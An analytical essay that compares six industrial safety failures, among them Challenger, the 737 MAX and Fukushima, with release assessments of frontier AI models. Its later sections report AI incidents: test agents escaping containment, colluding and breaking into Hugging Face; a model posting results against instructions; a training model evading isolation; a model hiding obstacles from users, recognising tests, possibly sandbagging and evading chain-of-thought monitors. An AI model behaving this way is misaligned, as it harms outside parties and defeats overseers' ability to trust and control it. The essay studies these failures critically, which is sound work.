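Boeing was confident in the 737's fuselage partly because of the pressure test on a new fuselage that Downer describes, and partly because its engineers had a theory about what would happen if the skin cracked. Metal strips called tear straps run around the fuselage, and the engineers expected a spreading crack to stop at the next strap. A flap of skin would then open, the cabin would lose pressure without breaking up, and everyone would see the damage. According to *Boeing 737-200*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), several tests and the fleet's record seemed to confirm this. Because the damage was expected to be obvious, the special inspection programme for older 737s left out the thin skin of the fuselage.

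On early 737s, Boeing relied on glue to carry the load where two panels of skin overlapped. In places the glue had never stuck properly, and moisture got in and loosened more of it. The rivets then had to carry the load, and small cracks grew around many neighbouring rivet holes. Cracks like these can join up suddenly. The design should have kept any damage to about 40 inches, according to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, but the designers had not allowed for many cracks at once. On Flight 243, about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away.

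By 1988 there had been many signs of trouble. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing had stopped making this kind of joint in 1972. By 1987 inspectors had found fatigue cracks at four places on other 737s, and Boeing told airlines how to check all the joints at risk. The FAA required checks of only the two joints that seemed most likely to crack, partly because checking the rest, including the one that later failed on Flight 243, would have been so much work. Boeing had also warned Aloha about the poor condition of its older 737s, but didn't tell the FAA. A passenger noticed a crack in the plane's skin as she boarded, but mentioned it only after the accident.

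The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, put most of the blame on Aloha's maintenance. This complicates Downer's view that the accident happened because engineers had good reasons to believe a false theory. The theory led Boeing and the FAA to think they could rely on people to notice a dangerous crack, but nobody noticed it because Aloha's maintenance was poor.

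The belief that damage would be obvious is the part most relevant to AI. A developer that releases models in steps expects to see small failures before large ones, much as the engineers expected a flap of the aircraft's skin to open before the fuselage broke up. The engineers had decades of flying experience behind their belief, far more than any developer has with a model. But a model's weights don't corrode, so the comparison doesn't extend to wear.

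### The Boeing 787's batteries (2013)

When Boeing chose rechargeable lithium-ion batteries for the 787, no large airliner had them permanently installed. In 2006 the FAA warned that these batteries were much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably. The agency wrote special rules for the 787, including one that required a design that would prevent this.

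Boeing estimated that a battery cell on the 787 would vent (release hot gas or fluid) about once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reports that this happened twice within ten days in January 2013, when the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours in total. One battery caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston, and another failed in flight over Japan and forced an emergency landing. Nobody died. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000, or about 1 in 19,000 if the estimate applied separately to each of the aircraft's two batteries.

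The estimate was based on about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, among which GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, reported no failures. If each cell had run continuously for two years, for example, the rule of three would put the failure rate of an eight-cell battery below about one in 10 million hours. So the calculation could have been sound, and the NTSB accepted that the method was normal in the industry. But the investigators found no documented comparison between the industrial cells' operating conditions and those in an aircraft, where cells go through repeated changes of altitude, for example.

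Boeing also needed to know whether one failing cell would set off the others. It relied mainly on a single test from 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a battery. Smoke came out, but the neighbouring cells only warmed up. The test used an early version of the battery at about the temperature of a typical flight, although Boeing allowed the battery to reach 70°C. The battery also wasn't electrically grounded, though it would be in the aircraft. After the incidents, Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries. The failure spread in both grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one. In an American test at 70°C, it spread even in an ungrounded battery.

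Boeing had considered whether a failure could spread from one battery cell to others and wrongly ruled it out. The failure was therefore unanticipated, but it wasn't an unknown unknown, because the FAA had named the danger years earlier. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA missed the mistake partly because Boeing's safety assessment never stated the assumption that a failure would stay in one cell, which made that assumption hard to challenge.

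Of the six cases, this one most resembles a release assessment for an AI model. The technology was new to its setting, much of the evidence came from an older product used elsewhere, and Boeing drew a general conclusion from one favourable test. AI developers have less excuse for generalising from a single test, since they can repeat it thousands of times without destroying anything.

Boeing's solution would also have worked without a correct theory of why the batteries failed. The company put each battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the plane, so the rest of the aircraft should be unharmed even if every cell fails. Draft FAA guidance that Boeing was already using had recommended this kind of caution wherever engineers could not fully justify a critical assumption.

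### The Boeing 737 MAX (2018–2019)

Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated it was too high.

Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that are rare on passenger flights. In March 2016, a year before the 737 MAX was certified, test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly close to a stall at lower speeds. Boeing changed MCAS to act at low speeds too and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. That month Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, because it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope." These details come from *The Design,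 Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

An international team of regulators found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe the change. In its hazard assessment, Boeing also didn't rate an unwanted activation of MCAS as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. The aircraft had two suitable sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had been more careful with an earlier version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version compared readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once each time it activated, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

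The low hazard rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. Fortune (2020) reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be "catastrophic". An employee emailed to ask whether Boeing should raise the risk rating. According to the House investigators, Boeing didn't properly address the concern or tell the FAA about it. This was more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger.

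Boeing and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure disagree about how much the FAA knew about MCAS. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing replies that its staff told the FAA about MCAS by name many times, and that FAA staff watched the stronger version during flight tests. The committee accepts that Boeing didn't hide MCAS, but found that separate groups at the FAA received only fragments of information about it. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed the certification and found gaps in what Boeing had told it, but no breach of the rules. An AI developer could likewise follow its own policy and still release a dangerous model.

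Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS, so its main mistake was to underestimate the danger. An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake, because developers change their products far more often than Boeing does. If a developer clears a model that can only read email and later lets it send email, the old risk rating no longer describes the product customers are using. The assumption that an employee will check the model's work is like Boeing's assumption about pilots, and developers can test it in the same way. Boeing's job was easier in one respect, because its engineers could work out exactly what MCAS would do with a false sensor reading, and nobody can do that for a language model given false information.

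### Nimrod XV230 (2006)

A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel touched a very hot pipe soon after the aircraft had refuelled in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case was only about a year and a half old.

The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), explained that the manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors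 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that they set out to collect documents showing that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps.

Parallel Project Training's summary of the review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that the safety case still marked 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that the fire risk which destroyed the aircraft was among those left unresolved. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials signed off the supposedly complete document during a PowerPoint session. None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed.

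The assessors had written this danger down but neither finished assessing it nor ruled it out, so this wasn't a failure that nobody anticipated. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The accident is therefore strong evidence that a safety case can reassure people without making anything safer, but weak evidence about dangers nobody can imagine.

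Haddon-Cave's criticisms matter to AI developers because they have begun to write safety cases. Many of the criticisms had been made before. In 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case began, another inquiry found that railway companies wrote safety cases to satisfy the rules and relied too much on outside consultants. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter, and have them argue that people are controlling the risks rather than that the system is safe.

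He also wanted the armed forces to write the documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The RAF used the Nimrod, but BAE Systems, which made it, wrote most of the safety case. AI developers already write their own safety cases, much as BAE Systems did, so the equivalent for AI would be to involve the people who use a model every day, including customers.

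A long clean record can also mislead AI developers. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because by 2006 the aircraft were old and the RAF was using them more heavily. With AI, each new model has new abilities, and people use it in new ways. Anthropic cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current models have no severe hidden misalignment, but that experience is good evidence only to the extent that the new models resemble the old ones.

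### Challenger (1986)

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission under William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but in cold weather the rubber was slow to spring back into shape, and hot gas escaped.

NASA and the rocket's maker, Morton Thiokol, had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings, which should never have happened according to the design. But whenever engineers found damage after a flight, they worked out an explanation and judged the next flight an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard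 by which they judge the next one.

Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, held the required reviews and believed their own conclusions. Many people had blamed the accident on managers who knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough, because careful people in the same position might have made the same decisions.

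Gas had once eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and officials called this a safety factor of three, since the ring could have lost three times as much. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without damage. The bridge has no safety factor even though it is still standing, because its design has already failed.

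Feynman also asked people how likely NASA was to lose a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger's last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12% per flight, so it couldn't justify the managers' figure. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after losing two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

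On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying at a lower temperature than on any previous flight. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. One of these managers later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that this time NASA seemed to want proof that it was unsafe. Nobody had formally decided to shift the burden of proof.

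The engineers' evidence looked weaker than it was because the discussion centred on the flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 17°C or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest. NASA already had these figures and could have found the pattern without imagining a new danger.

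Two of the other cases were similar. Haddon-Cave applied the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to the Nimrod's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which had alarmed nobody. The NTSB found that Aloha's pilots and mechanics had come to treat signs of corrosion as normal. An AI developer runs the same risk if each new model exceeds its instructions slightly more often and staff compare it only with the last one. They can guard against this by setting a limit before the tests and requiring anyone who wants to relax it to justify the change.

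### Fukushima (2011)

Tokyo Electric Power Company had to protect its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant against the largest tsunami it considered realistic. It estimated this height at 5.7 metres in 2002 and raised it to about 6 metres in 2009. In March 2011, a tsunami of around 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and cut off the power needed to cool the reactors.

TEPCO's staff had calculated a wave of almost that height three years earlier. In 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake researchers had concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. In 2008 TEPCO assumed such an earthquake off Fukushima and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Its executives doubted that assumption, so they asked an engineering society to study it and didn't strengthen the plant in the meantime.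 The company reported the figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

The Japanese parliament's inquiry called the accident man-made and concluded that TEPCO and the regulators should have foreseen it. In TEPCO's defence, it was reasonable to check a surprising result that depended on a disputed theory. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the government, partly because the real earthquake was much larger than the one in the calculation. A sea wall built for the calculated wave would probably not have kept the water out. A dissenting judge argued that waterproofing important rooms could have prevented the accident. Waterproofing helps against floods of many sizes and directions, so TEPCO could have done it without deciding whether the theory was right.

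The plant kept running while the experts studied the question, so in practice TEPCO treated the danger as absent until somebody proved otherwise. Collman and colleagues objected to the same kind of reasoning when Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its policy. A developer that needs more time to study a danger can restrict the model until it has an answer. But AI developers would find it harder to do what TEPCO's staff did. Geologists can look for traces of tsunamis from a thousand years ago, but frontier models have no such history.

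### How many of these failures nobody anticipated

All six assessments wrongly cleared what they assessed, but for different reasons. The table gives the main fault in each, although most had several.

| Case | Main fault | Who knew of the danger beforehand | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha 243 | Wrong theory | Boeing and the FAA knew the joints were cracking, but not what that could lead to | Testing old and damaged aircraft |
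| Boeing 787 | Unrepresentative test | The FAA had warned of thermal runaway; Boeing thought it would stay in one cell | Repeated tests in the worst conditions, or a steel enclosure from the start |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Change after assessment | A test pilot and at least one other employee | A new assessment when the software gained power |
| Nimrod | Paper compliance | The authors of the safety case, who had listed the hazard | No sign-off while serious hazards were open |
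| Challenger | Discounted warning | Engineers at the rocket's maker | Limits set in advance, and engineers with the power to stop a launch |
| Fukushima | Excluded danger | TEPCO's own staff | Temporary protection during the study |

None of the six dangers was an unknown unknown, because somebody had identified each one, at least in outline, before the accident. The Aloha and 787 failures were still unanticipated in the sense that matters for release assessments, because the 737's designers had not considered that many small cracks might join up, and Boeing had ruled out the possibility of a battery failure spreading. Fukushima is borderline. TEPCO left the large wave out of the plant's design, but it had put off the question rather than shown that the wave couldn't happen. In the other three cases, the people responsible for the assessment had considered the danger and underestimated it,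 left it unresolved or accepted it.

The warnings about the 737 MAX, Nimrod, Challenger and Fukushima were all specific enough for someone to build a test or a safeguard from them at the time. The Boeing pilot had already run the test, and TEPCO's staff had calculated the height of the wave in metres. Hindsight may still exaggerate how much people knew. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records on the 737 MAX, and anyone who searches that many pages after a crash will probably find something that looks like a warning. Inquiries also seldom count the equally specific warnings that came to nothing.

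A critic could also object that these were mostly mature technologies. By 1988 engineers had studied metal fatigue for over a century, so it isn't surprising that somebody had noticed the cracks. Frontier models are much newer, and there may be nobody to warn of a failure in advance. The 787's batteries, the newest technology of the six, fit this argument because their failure was unanticipated, but the Aloha accident doesn't, because it involved aluminium, the material aircraft makers understood best.

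Thiokol's engineers described the danger the night before Challenger launched, so the disaster is poor evidence that assessors will be blindsided by dangers nobody imagined. It is better evidence that an organisation can know about a danger and clear the launch anyway. That supports the weak claim that assessments will miss or misjudge something, but not the stronger claim that they will miss a kind of failure nobody had listed.

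A longer list of dangers would not have prevented most of these accidents. Imagining new hazards for the Nimrod, for example, would not have resolved the old ones that were left open. Developers need more varied tests, and reviewers who don't share their assumptions, to catch wrong theories and unrealistic tests. They also need a rule that an unresolved warning stops the release, and a person with the authority to enforce it, for cases where somebody has already raised the danger.

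Some precautions would limit the damage whether the assessors never thought of the cause or knew about it and did nothing. Examples include the 787's steel battery enclosure, waterproof rooms at Fukushima and a larger exclusion zone at Castle Bravo.

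## What has happened to assessments of frontier models so far

No official board investigates AI model failures as the NTSB investigates plane crashes. Outsiders mostly learn that an assessment went wrong from the developer, and sometimes from the victim. In most cases, the accounts published since 2025 are detailed enough to examine whether the danger surprised the developer or somebody there already knew about it.

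### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the checks.

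OpenAI produces updates like this by having the model write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This time OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

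Automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results, and later said this was "the wrong call".

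The A/B test was almost certain to favor the new model because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and which answers users preferred, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that flatters people will do well on both measures. Testing ten times as many users would have made the result more precise but no better at exposing the flattery, much as more rounds of Boeing's pressure test would not have exposed the faulty theory behind it.

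OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and the company's published description of how its models should behave discourages it. But no release test measured it, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. The mechanism, in which several apparently good changes added up to a bad one, may have been unanticipated.

OpenAI gives no figures on how often its testers' unease turns out to be justified, so we can't tell whether it should have listened to them this time. If experienced testers find something slightly off in nearly every update, their comments on this one carried little information. OpenAI has changed its rule anyway, and now promises to block a launch on the basis of such impressions even when the numbers look good.

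Releasing a model and watching what happens worked fairly well in this case. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday staff could see the problem, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If all of them had used the new version, and each had faced a one-in-a-million risk of serious harm, about 500 people would have been seriously harmed in those few days. OpenAI gave no estimate of the actual harm.

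### METR's warning about unreleased models

Three months before the GPT-4o update, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that developers were wrong to concentrate their tests on public release. Crash-testing a car before selling it makes sense because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Somebody might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals its developers never intended. A company can end the danger from internal use by switching the model off, but the danger of theft lasts as long as it keeps the weights.

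METR still considered tests before release useful and probably necessary. It also wanted developers to test models before employees used them widely, and to forecast what the next model could do. It asked for closer monitoring of internal use and much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Korzekwa had raised a similar objection two years earlier, but METR added precautions that developers could adopt immediately.

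### Tests that did the harm themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Transformer reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails. The agents escaped their closed environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test.

METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

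Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Anadolu Agency reported that three organisations were affected and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

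OpenAI's staff wrongly assumed that the closed environment would contain the agents, that separating the agents would keep them from cooperating, and that the agents would just try to complete the test. Many of the agents investigated its scoring system instead. These mistakes mattered more because the guardrails were off. Testers remove guardrails because refusals can hide an ability, but the more fully they draw out a dangerous ability, the more they depend on containment.

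Anthropic's failure looks more ordinary. If staff had set up the tests correctly, the models might never have reached real organisations, so these breaches are weak evidence about dangers nobody can imagine. But they suggest that the tests left too little margin for human error, which anyone planning a dangerous test should expect.

#### How long it took to find out

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, had probably been responsible.

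Another case took much longer to become public. An unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company had celebrated the model's mathematical ability, which made headlines in May, without mentioning its behaviour. OpenAI has said that its existing evaluations missed new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks, and this appears to be the same model.

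OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff for a time, which no law required. An employee pointed out that the company had sent a popular tool back for more testing even though this slowed its own research. That is to OpenAI's credit, but for those ten weeks, other developers could not learn from the incident, and anyone judging OpenAI's safety had an incomplete record. More cases followed, and ITPro reports that AI agents had hacked an Australian government website, among other places.

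### What took the developers by surprise

OpenAI had already listed cyberattacks as a danger, and METR had warned that models might misbehave before release. Under the fair rule proposed earlier, a warning counts if somebody could have built a test or a safeguard from it. METR's warning partly meets that standard, because OpenAI could have followed METR's advice to watch its agents more closely inside the company. But the warning did not describe agents attacking another company because of a test, and the earlier testing METR called for would not have helped, because in this case the test created the danger.

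OpenAI probably did not anticipate the route the agents took. It later concluded that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models, according to IT之家, so it had presumably been relying on isolation. If staff had considered an escape and ruled it out, the failure was still unanticipated in the sense that matters for assessments. But the possibility of escape was already known, because METR had described models that might copy their own weights out of the company.

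The scale of the attack, which several hundred agents joined through a channel they were not supposed to have, is a better candidate for a real surprise. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, says that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. The attack illustrates this well. But people had already described the danger in outline, including a commenter who made a similar point in 2023 with the example of Europe in 1913.

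On 20 September, a research model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. This failure is harder to call unanticipated, because OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents two months earlier and knew from experience that a model might do this. IT之家 reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and that its frontier training environments no longer have a live connection to the internet.

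That simple precaution doesn't require anyone to predict how the next model might get out, and OpenAI could have taken it before July. It would have made some research slower or less realistic, and before anything had gone wrong, those drawbacks probably seemed larger than the benefit. So it is clearer that the developers failed to prepare than that they failed to foresee the problem.

### A model that OpenAI held back

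On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised or for how it described its work to them. According to CBS News, Jain also described a trade-off, in which a model that gives up at the first obstacle rarely oversteps its authority but isn't much use. GPT-6.1 was less prone to giving up in this way than earlier models.

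The release assessment worked as intended. The tests found a problem, and the company withheld the model from customers even though it had wanted to release it. Baronchelli thought it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since we don't ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

The decision is less informative about dangers nobody has listed. By September, staying within authorised limits was one of the things OpenAI watched most closely, and it had designed its tests to measure this. Catching a fault there shows that the company can find a problem it is looking for and will act on what it finds. We also can't be sure that the model was too dangerous to release. Baronchelli noted that the published information doesn't indicate how likely it was to cause harm, and OpenAI has not stated its standard for release as a number, so outsiders can't tell how far the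 model fell short.

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the decision but objected that it depended entirely on the company's voluntary process. He also warned that if a developer trains a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem, the cause of the problem may remain, which is a version of the old complaint about training on the test set. He said we therefore need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

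GPT-6.1 also weakens the argument that one well-behaved model is good evidence about the next. Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Within weeks, OpenAI was withholding Astra's successor, GPT-6.1, because it did not stay within its scope well enough. Anthropic's argument against severe hidden misalignment relies partly on experience with earlier models, and in OpenAI's case that kind of experience would have been misleading after a single update.

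OpenAI has been fairly open about such limits. On 9 September it expanded its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain which alignment tests it had written only after training the model, and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. The model can't have learned to pass those particular tests during training, although it may have practised on similar ones. The revision also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* noted that although OpenAI considered Astra its best-aligned model yet, the model was also harder to monitor through its written chain of thought.

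### What had changed by GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This raises the question of whether the new model still had GPT-6.1's faults.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes and discusses highlights of the system card that compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous Astra release. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, especially those in which the model works as an agent, which is some reassurance about staying within authorised limits. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

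OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, one of which was how the model described its work to users. On part of that problem, GPT-6.2, which OpenAI did release, was worse than GPT-6, the model customers already had. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 was, and OpenAI may have had good reason to think the remaining fault was tolerable. A comparison with GPT-6 can't settle either question.

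The comparison is also harder to interpret because GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that a similar score from such a model means that developers are losing ground. A rough calculation shows why that could be right. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would with customers. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests and misbehaves in a fraction m of them overall, its rate of misbehaviour with customers is

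m / (1 − a)

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1% and it recognises half of the tests, its real rate is 2%. If the next model has the same measured rate but recognises three-quarters of the tests, its real rate is 4%. These numbers are invented, and the assumption may be wrong. A model might recognise a test and behave as it would anyway, in which case its measured rate is its real rate.

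OpenAI and an outside tester also got different biology results for GPT-6.2. In OpenAI's own tests, it did slightly worse than GPT-6 on the High-threshold tests and slightly better overall on the Critical-threshold tests, whereas the outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi's best guess is that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. If he is right, the biology results understate what the model can do, which is the kind of error that leads to a false clearance. Different test questions could also explain the disagreement.

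OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation, and tightened access to the versions of the model with fewer restrictions. It adjusted the model's refusals after finding that the model had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. These safeguards could limit the damage from a fault that no test had found. However, in some tests GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, so at least one safeguard had become weaker.

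### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios published an account based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees feared that the companies' unreleased models had become too powerful to release safely, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

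They worried mainly about two problems. A model that learns by earning rewards for passing tests can also learn to exploit the rewards and get around restrictions. Models also increasingly conceal their reasoning, or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that the sources described tests in which the models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Some employees believed executives were "out of touch" with how severe the risks were, in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

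OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back a release even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that Anthropic had shown such caution by delaying the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Anthropic's reply is similar to what METR had argued nearly two years earlier, and it is a good answer to the employees who would solve the problem by never releasing the models. Neither company addressed the claim that testers had sometimes been unable to control a model.

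It is hard to know how much weight to give this account. The sources know the models much better than outsiders do, and in most of the industrial accidents discussed earlier, somebody inside the organisation had understood the danger. But the sources are anonymous, and they are only two dozen people at two large companies. We don't know how many of their colleagues disagree, and the account doesn't describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to check them. The fears also concern dangers that researchers named years ago. Even if entirely justified, they support the worry that developers may see a danger and carry on, rather than the claim that assessments will miss something nobody had thought of.

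Outside assessors could help settle this if they were free to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that employees help an assessor find blind spots. She thought only two of OpenAI's four new outside assessors seemed to have permission to speak to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

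OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But the best warning about GPT-4o was a vague impression among a few testers, which an assessor who reads only formal results could easily miss. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but employees may hesitate to share such an impression if their employer has to know about the conversation.

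### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

| Case | Kind of failure | Who found it | How long it took | How bad it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | False clearance; no release test for a known danger | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback | Two days after the rollout ended, and about two more to withdraw it | Possible exposure of hundreds of millions of people; actual harm unknown |
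| Results posted on GitHub, by mid-May 2026 | Misbehaviour before release that existing tests had missed | OpenAI | Time to detection unknown; at least ten weeks to disclosure | Private test results became public |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Harm during misconfigured tests | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed it | Three to four months from the earliest tests to disclosure | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
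| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Harm during a test; containment failed | Hugging Face | A week from the end of the attack until OpenAI traced it to its agents | Break-in at another company, involving about 700 agents |
| Escape during training, September 2026 | Containment failed again | OpenAI | Time to detection unknown; training stopped for 11 days | Limited internet access; no known victim |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None known; possibly a false alarm | OpenAI | Before release | No known harm to customers; a delay of under two months |

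Only two of these six cases, GPT-4o and GPT-6.1, concerned a decision about public release. In the other four, the model misbehaved before any such decision, but those cases still count against the developers' wider risk assessments, which by 2026 were supposed to cover training and internal use.

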